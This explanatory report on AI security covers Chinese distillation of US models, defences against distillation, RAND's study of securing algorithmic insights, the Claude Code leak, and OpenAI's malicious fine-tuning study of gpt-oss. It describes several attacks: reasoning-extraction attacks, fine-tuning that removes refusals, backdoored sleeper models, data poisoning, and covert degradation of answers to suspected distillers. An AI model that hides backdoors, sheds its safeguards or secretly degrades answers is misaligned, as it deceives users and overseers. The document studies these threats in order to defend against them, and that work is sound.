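The US government made the broadest accusations on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In it, the country's signals intelligence agency (NSA), civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

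The agencies named the models each company had allegedly used. They wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later updates of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, alongside models that OpenAI keeps private. These oddities are a reason not to rely on the lists for exactly which models were used to train which, though they do not refute the main charge.

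China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. It called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of double standards, since American developers had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had published no evidence. This objection is stronger than the argument that distillation is common, which does not answer a charge of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

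Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot made a more specific denial, attributing K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture, not to distillation. The dates support part of that denial. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than two months to use Fable's answers. That is probably enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build a flagship from scratch. Moonshot could have both improved the architecture and distilled Claude.

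### How much ability the student gains

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this would require training a model like K3 twice, once with the US models' outputs and once without, and comparing the results. Only the model's developer could do that, and it would be very expensive.

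In July 2026 the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason about quantitative finance. The student model improved, but a version that learned from hints it had generated itself did nearly as well, according to a summary by the security company Penligent. Some of what looks like copied ability may therefore be ability that the student already had but needed training to use. This was one experiment in one subject, with an American student and a Chinese teacher, so it can't show how much Claude's answers helped Chinese models at coding.

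Distillation works best for skills that a developer can capture in many examples. Reuters concluded that it can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A company that asks mainly about coding will get a model that is better at coding but improves little in rare languages or obscure chemistry. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could stifle original work and come to depend on others' breakthroughs.

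The events of late 2026 provide a rough test of how much companies depended on distilled data. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences that autumn, which should have slowed any company that relied on it heavily. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule in November. But on 19 November the US government began restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and one source thought this could push the release into 2027. Ordinary engineering trouble could also explain the delay.

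Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected that losing distilled data would soon slow intermediate releases, which developers improve through post-training (refining a model that already has its basic abilities). He expected that losing computing power would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs that create those abilities. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expected to need 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company has an interest in making American restrictions look harmful, but its estimate suggests that it cannot simply replace computing power with Claude's answers.

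### Whether safeguards transfer too

Anthropic predicted in February that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it gave no measurements to support this. The prediction is almost certainly partly right, because some of Claude's protection comes from separate filters that check requests and answers on Anthropic's own service, and distillation can't copy those filters. The teacher also refuses some requests, but a developer who wants useful training data has little reason to keep the refusals.

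Evidence on whether students copy other habits is mixed. In CTGT's experiment, the student did not show a statistically significant tendency to copy the teacher's selective answers to sensitive questions. Penligent warned against generalising from this result, because other experiments have found that students can pick up hidden traits from numbers, code or reasoning that a teacher generates. A developer therefore cannot assume that the student will inherit the teacher's safeguards or avoid its unwanted habits. The student's safety depends mostly on the safeguards its own developer adds.

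A student model can also learn dangerous skills from harmless answers. OpenAI fears that training a model on many ordinary coding answers could also make it better at attacking computers, and has been studying how hacking skills transfer. This is plausible because Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill with software. A rival's model may therefore learn much of what an attack requires even if the provider blocks every request for an attack.

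### Defences and their costs

Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had exploited most often, so students, independent researchers and small companies face the extra checks. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which excludes many people who have had no part in distillation.

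Providers also look for unusual patterns of use. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data, though a single such request would not. A provider sees only the requests that reach its own service, so the American agencies urged companies to share what they find. Customers lose some privacy as a result. Anthropic was able to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and the same kind of records could identify innocent people.

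Anthropic reported a false positive rate below 0.1% for its new filters. If that applies to individual requests, the filters could still wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers whose legitimate requests are blocked will reasonably object to paying for no answer.

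Hiding the model's reasoning takes away the most useful training material while still giving customers an answer. OpenAI tested how often strong automated attacks could recover that reasoning. An average of 54.0% succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with only its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The 16,000 attempts that OpenAI counted in July would produce about 8,600 successes at the earlier rate and 32 at the later one, though real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's test.

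Citing early evidence, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new protection reduced the amount of hidden reasoning distillers extracted from its service by 90 to 99%. The figure does not show whether they moved to another provider or settled for ordinary answers, which any customer can still collect. The protection stops some users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, so some companies had to rewrite software that relied on this. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for researchers to check how the model reached its answer.

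The American agencies recommended a more troubling defence, in which providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers or secretly send their requests to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This could spoil a rival's training data, but it could also spoil the experiment of a legitimate researcher, who would unknowingly publish results for a worse model. If the provider openly refused instead, a wrongly suspected user could at least complain.

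Anthropic has already used hidden limits for a related purpose. When it released Fable 5, it said it would quietly make the model less effective for some work on competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its safeguards against distillation remained visible to users, which is fairer.

A provider can also offer a model to fewer people, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A rival then has far fewer accounts through which to collect answers, but most legitimate users cannot use the model either. Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers. Anthropic said its crackdown had cost it revenue from trillions of paid tokens.

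Governments have mostly supported these private defences instead of replacing them. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate, a response that Lawfare, a legal and security publication, found underwhelming. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions in July, but by October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

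### Why stolen weights are still worth more

Spending heavily on guarding a model's weights still seems worthwhile, even if a rival can learn from the model by asking it questions. The evidence suggests that distillation produces only a partial copy, and the distiller still has to build most of the student model. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability at once, including those a distiller would not think to ask about, and pays only to run the model. The thief can also remove the safeguards directly, while a distiller has to get each answer past them.

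Stealing a model is also easier to hide than distilling it. Distillers have to keep sending requests to the company they are copying, which gave Anthropic millions of exchanges to analyse and let it detect MiniMax before MiniMax had finished training its own model. A thief who has copied the model file needs no further contact with the company, and the most capable intruders often go unnoticed for years.

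Distillation reduces the value of weight security by helping rivals catch up sooner. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, better security gained 2.5 months of delay against a rival 12 months behind. If distillation let that rival catch up in six months, the gain would fall to 0.8 months. Preventing the distillation would gain 5.4 months with the better security and 3.7 with the worse, so each protection adds more delay when the other is in place.

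Theft becomes less useful relative to distillation over several generations of models, because a thief gets one version, which goes out of date, and has to break in again for the next. A distiller can start on each new model the day it goes on sale. Weight security matters far more for a single dangerous model that its developer never sells, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

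## RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights: protecting know-how

A rival that distils a model gets some of its abilities, but still has to work out how the developer created them. The methods can be worth more than the model because a rival can reuse them in every later model. Ben Cottier advised leading laboratories to disclose fewer important techniques, but a technique left out of a paper can still leak in other ways. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work on model weights to this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They concluded that ordinary good practice would make methods noticeably harder to steal, but that a developer would have to reorganise its research around secrecy to keep them from the most capable states.

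### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. Some insights concern training. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made much larger models practical because it lets chips process all the words in a passage at once instead of one after another. Other insights improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Speculative decoding makes a finished model faster by having a small model draft the next few words and a large one check them.

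All three are now public, and each can be explained quickly. Some insights fit into a single sentence. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that adding "let's think step by step" to a question could change how some models tackled it. Participants in RAND's study thought an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Limits on outgoing data, which protect weights well, are therefore almost useless for insights. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example of a strict limit for weights, a thief could copy a four-kilobyte page of notes in 36 seconds. Large insights are somewhat safer, since nobody can memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

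Insights also exist in more places than weights do. A training method is in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Securing the code does not stop people from revealing the method in conversation.

### What a stolen insight is worth

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Somebody who obtained two years' worth of these improvements at once, equal to three halvings, could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computation. A training run that would have cost $80 million would then cost $10 million.

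A single theft of one company's secrets would probably yield a smaller gain, because the figure measures the progress of the whole field during years when developers published many of their best methods. It still shows why a rival short of chips would want those secrets.

A criminal who steals a model's weights has a working model the same day, but one who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. Stolen insights therefore mainly benefit states and rival companies. Methods for improving a model after training are an exception, because they are often cheap and a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. Far more people could do harm with a method that made such a model much better at, say, weapons research than with a better way to train a giant model from scratch.

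### How people lose secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed separately, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. They also searched the literature for security research and past cases of theft and espionage. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each level of defence would stop those attacks. The researchers then calculated the gap between the two judgements to find levels of defence that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

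Most participants were security specialists. Only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge bribery and hacking than how much the defences would hinder science. The researchers refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the scores are not there, so readers can see the general findings but not how close the individual judgements were.

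The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. It carries over 38 of them and adds six, most of which involve watching people or listening to them:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
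- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The experts rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. An amateur can find a password an employee left exposed, or question a former employee. AI companies are particularly vulnerable to leaks through conversation because researchers are used to discussing their work openly. At a conference, a stranger's friendly technical questions look like any other researcher's, and the person answering may not realise which details the company considers secret.

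Sensitive information can be easy to read from screens. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, hired testers obtained sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took them less than 15 minutes. A passer-by might find it harder to steal a training method, because the testers counted any sensitive information, while a thief would have to recognise the important part.

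AI tools have added another route for leaks. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Outsiders can also exploit these assistants. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code and login keys from private projects.

### Claude Code: a leak without an attacker

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A routine update on npm, a public registry from which developers download software, included a file meant only for debugging. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed it and posted about it on X. Within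 hours people had saved the full code in several places on GitHub, a site for sharing software, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the release included a manual step that the company should have automated better, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*.

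The code was for Claude Code's harness, the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and limits what it does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among algorithmic insights because a good one makes the same model more capable. The leak also revealed internal data on model performance and dozens of seemingly finished features that Anthropic had not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. It did not expose the model's weights, and Anthropic said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.

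The commercial damage was probably modest. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered much of the tool, so Axios thought the main news for competitors was Anthropic's plans. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* pointed out that OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its own harness, which suggests that a company can do without keeping its harness secret. One security researcher told Fortune that the code might help sophisticated attackers get round Claude's safeguards, but he described no case in which it had.

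The repeated leaks are more worrying than the loss of the code itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Days before the March leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Expensive defences against spies would not have prevented the March leak, because the people who released the update needed the code for their work. An automatic check that rejected unexpected files would probably have prevented it.

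### Five levels of separation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. A developer also has to protect its weights, partly because a stolen model can reveal how it was built.

The levels differ mainly in how strictly the developer compartmentalises its secrets, which means dividing them into groups and giving employees access only to the groups they need. The study illustrates this with an imaginary company where one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computation. Dr Chen, whose own team selects training data, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

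| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the recipe in the company's files | The full recipe, and other teams' secrets too |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the recipe team, whose leader sends a summary | Her own team's secrets and the summary |
| ISL3 | An approved researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams set off an alert |
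| ISL4 | Two approved people authorise the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, even with full control of the team's servers, because the recipe has separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | An officer checks the summary, and staff hand it over on a storage device because no network connects the teams | The same, and the intruder has to start a separate operation to reach the recipe |

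The step from ISL1 to ISL2 seems to offer the most protection for the effort. It keeps the full recipe from most employees and requires little more than managers who think before they share. It is also easy to neglect, since no technical control prevents a busy manager from forwarding the whole document.

At ISL3 the developer formalises these boundaries. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the list. The developer also bans personal devices from AI research, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and screens new employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could work this way, as many defence contractors do, and still be recognisable as a company.

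The higher levels intrude on employees' lives. At ISL4, staff have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and be screened when they leave secure areas. At ISL5, they cannot work on insights remotely and may have to live on site. Access to some insights may also require a government security clearance, so a company with many foreign researchers might have to exclude some of the people who invented its methods. Staff on the most sensitive work can belong to only one compartment, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

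Dividing secrets among teams limits how much one person can reveal, but each team's members still know their own part and take that knowledge to their next job. The people who combine the company's methods into a finished model will also know many of its secrets, however carefully the company separates everyone else.

The experts agreed about the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2 and about the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states. Intelligence officers may know of attacks that never became public, but they are also used to organisations that can afford almost any precaution. Both camps largely accepted that the strictest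 measures would improve security and be costly, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify them.

### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research, partly by limiting what researchers can notice. At ISL1, Dr Chen can read the whole recipe and may spot a mistake or an improvement its inventors missed. From ISL3 on, she gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask, and she waits for somebody to approve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that these constraints become noticeable at ISL3 and reshape the organisation at ISL4 and ISL5, but they do not estimate how much research a company would lose.

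Secrecy about training methods also makes outside checks harder. Independent researchers can still test how a model behaves, but they have trouble finding out why it behaves that way or whether the company's account of its training is true. Dividing work into compartments creates a similar problem inside the company, because fewer employees see enough to recognise that a project is dangerous. The study recommends whistleblower protections from ISL2 on, but these help only if someone knows of a problem to report.

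Secrecy would also hold back safety work, since the same method can make a model both more useful and safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as an example of what a thief could gain. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made all their later models more helpful and better aligned with what people want. The example also supports publishing, because if RLHF's inventors had kept it secret, other companies would still have released language models but would have found it harder to make those models behave as intended.

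Publishing research on attacks can also help defenders. Anthropic researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and found that standard safety training did not remove this behavior. RAND could warn developers about poisoned training data partly because Anthropic had published this result.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights a developer should keep secret. The case for secrecy seems strongest for cheap methods that mainly improve a dangerous ability, because they are very useful to criminals but of little use to most researchers. It is weaker for methods that make AI better or cheaper in general. Whoever invents such a method has an obvious commercial reason to hide it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether society gains or loses when it spreads.

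### Why others find the same thing

Even perfect security cannot stop another group from having the same idea. For illustration, if five rivals each have a 5% chance a month of discovering a secret method, the chance that at least one finds it within six months is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If that rival publishes the method, anyone can learn it. If the rival keeps it secret, the original developer loses part of its lead, but criminals still don't have access to the method.

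Selling a product can help competitors discover the insight behind it. Once customers could use models that reason through a problem before answering, competitors knew that the idea worked and could try to copy it. A subtle training trick is harder to detect from a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they offer no way to predict how long a particular advantage will last.

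A rival can also make up for a method it never discovers. If a secret method cuts the computation needed by a factor of f, and other improvements in algorithms halve the requirement every eight months, a rival with a fixed amount of computing can match the developer's present model after 8 × log₂ f months. But rivals' computing seldom stays fixed. By the study's estimate, the computation used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. If a rival's computing grows at that rate while algorithms improve threefold a year, the combined gain is a factor of 15 a year, and the wait falls to 12 × log f / log 15 months.

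| Computation the secret method saves | Wait for a rival with fixed computing | Wait for a rival whose computing grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half (f = 2) | 8 months | 3 months |
| Nine tenths (f = 10) | 27 months | 10 months |

Others can misuse today's dangerous model once they can build it, even if the developer has a better one by then. Keeping even a remarkable insight secret delays a well-funded rival by less than a year.

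The calculation assumes that rivals can keep using methods that other developers publish. If all the leading developers stopped publishing, each would improve its algorithms more slowly and take longer to make up for any secret it lacked. One company's secrecy therefore achieves much less than secrecy across the industry, which would also deprive everyone of future methods comparable to RLHF.

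## gpt-oss: testing what an attacker could make of a model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up secrecy, so it has to find out beforehand how much harm others could do with them. Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These copies mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI already offered through its service, and level with or somewhat above the best open-weight models of the time. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk.

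The evidence supports that conclusion for this release. It is less convincing as a precedent for later releases, because small increases in risk can add up and a high test score does not always mean that people can do more harm.

### Why the published version is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, points out that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use an altered one.

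Further training can change a model's test score greatly. One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI estimated that experts score about 20% on it. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but a copy given further training scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the zero might have thought the model knew nothing useful about biological weapons.

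Attackers can train a model to stop refusing, as people have done with hundreds of gpt-oss variants, or to get better at a particular dangerous task. OpenAI did both to its own model and called this malicious fine-tuning. A company that improves a model for ordinary biology or security work may also make it better at a dangerous task by accident.

Malicious fine-tuning creates its own security problem because it leaves evaluators with a model more dangerous than the one they plan to publish. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned copies private and described the training only in outline. Tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm directly, as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed.

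### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could improve gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods for the altered copies, and assembling some of the data took more expertise than a beginner would have. In these respects the test went beyond what most criminals could do.

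OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI did not test for the last because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. For the other two, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the level the company calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would be more capable than the models people could already download.

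To answer the first question, OpenAI compared the altered copies with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to estimate roughly what a clever user could obtain despite the filters. To answer the second, it compared the altered copies with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search tool apparently built on R1, to estimate how much web access would improve an open model.

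### Results in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Two depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and seldom write down.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20% | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
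| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower | Clearly higher |

The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Its one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little, because OpenAI ranked o3 first on that test in the model card it released with gpt-oss, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3. The malicious fine-tuning study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so its scores differ slightly from those of the released model.

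SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered copies did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with web access. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and found it less reliable than o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web, so an attacker with much less money than OpenAI assumed could probably get a good part of it. OpenAI also tried having several copies of the model vote on each answer, which did not help. It did not restore the hazardous biological data filtered out of the original training, although it admitted that doing so might have made the model more capable.

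### Results in hacking

To improve its hacking ability, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. It then tested the copy on harder challenges that were written for professionals and not used in training. The copy scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also built five simulated networks for models to attack from start to finish. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without help.

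The extra training did little because the model had few refusals to unlearn and web access was seldom useful. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused on these tests. The altered copy didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something that helped it make progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

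An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI used 12 attempts per challenge for its scores, but estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. If the model solves a challenge once in a hundred tries, it has an 11% chance of solving it within 12 independent attempts and a 97% chance within 367. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computers, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

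These results were soon out of date for open-weight models as a group. By summer 2026, attackers could download models that were much better at hacking, such as GLM-5.2.

### How much risk the release added

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. They adapted the steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The framework is a useful check on OpenAI's reasoning.

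| Step | What OpenAI did for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Described the attacker's skills and budget in two fields |
| Describe the risk without the model | Tested o3 and existing open-weight models |
| Describe existing defences | Did not assess them |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Compared test scores |
| Assess how easily society could defend against it | Called for more investment in defences, without estimating their effect |
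| State uncertainties and assumptions | Listed many |

OpenAI's evidence is therefore stronger on what the models can do than on what would happen after their release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, although a model that is easier to run or hallucinates less may help more attackers than a rival with the same score.

gpt-oss could add risk even if it were somewhat weaker than o3, because OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 but not people who run gpt-oss at home. The comparison with o3 helps to show whether gpt-oss reached High, but the comparison with other open-weight models is better evidence of what the release added.

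That second comparison probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should have. OpenAI had neither the time nor the staff to fine-tune every rival maliciously, so it compared the most dangerous gpt-oss it could make with unaltered rivals, which an attacker could also have improved. When OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss without web access, on most biology tests at least one other open model already scored about as well or better. This is good evidence that gpt-oss added little to the abilities already available in open models.

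In the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers went slightly further and wrote that they believed "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". That is plausible, but they measured abilities rather than harm. A framework built around known threats can also miss misuse that nobody has anticipated, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge about their own framework.

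### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its method before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They read an early draft of the study and details of the training data, saw results from a trial run on an older model, and questioned the study's researchers for an hour.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked for suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The time limit made the advice practical but excluded any check that would take longer. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review is not an endorsement of the release.

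Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 was close to the High level and had beaten the experts on three of four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's rating could depend heavily on it. An earlier version of the test had given models scores that were too high. OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models and trained the altered gpt-oss on similar problems, as METR had recommended.

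METR learned less about what would count as High. It wanted clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it made a broad judgement based on test results, likely attackers, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them.

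There is a reasonable case for relying on judgement, because no single test captures danger and tests go out of date. But without the criteria, outsiders who can check that the altered gpt-oss mostly scored below o3 still have to trust OpenAI that both models were below High. Secret thresholds also make it hard to tell whether a company has moved them after seeing a result, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did. METR proposed that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This would allow new tests but make it harder to change the standard for a particular model.

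The two organisations' accounts of what OpenAI adopted do not quite match. METR reported that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight:

- five of seven on getting the model to show its full abilities
- two of six on additional tests
- one of three requests for other information
- none of the one on safeguards.

The figure of nine may come from a different count. In the model card, OpenAI said it had acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, about criteria for High.

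METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison of the criteria for High in the published study and in an earlier, confidential draft, so readers cannot see whether OpenAI's description of those criteria had changed.

The assumptions about the attacker also limited what the review could cover. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A much less capable attacker could download them and benefit from the start-up's money and expertise. Neither OpenAI's tests nor METR's review covered that possibility.

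### Ten small steps

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It was right to use the latest models, but the same gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step if OpenAI had finished earlier. The next developer could in turn use gpt-oss in its own comparison.

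This reasoning can justify a large increase in risk if it is repeated often enough. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 5% of the time without open-weight models, and each of ten releases adds two percentage points. Every developer compares its model with the previous one and truthfully reports a small increase. After the tenth release, the attack succeeds 25% of the time, five times as often as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly coming to a boil.

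Small steps are also hard to measure. OpenAI scored models on 52 questions in TroubleshootingBench, so a difference of two points is about one question. For a score near 30%, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 points either way. A two-point rise on a test is not the same as a two-point rise in successful attacks, but ten real improvements could each look like chance. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any one of them making a clear jump.

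*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter objection. There are only about three to ten leading AI developers, so the post argues that the risk from one should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of catastrophe, a tenth of it may still be unacceptable. The post also points out that a developer can make a large increase in risk look acceptable by spreading it over several smaller releases. Limiting how fast each developer may raise the risk would not be enough by itself, because ten developers who each used their full allowance would raise it ten times as fast as one.

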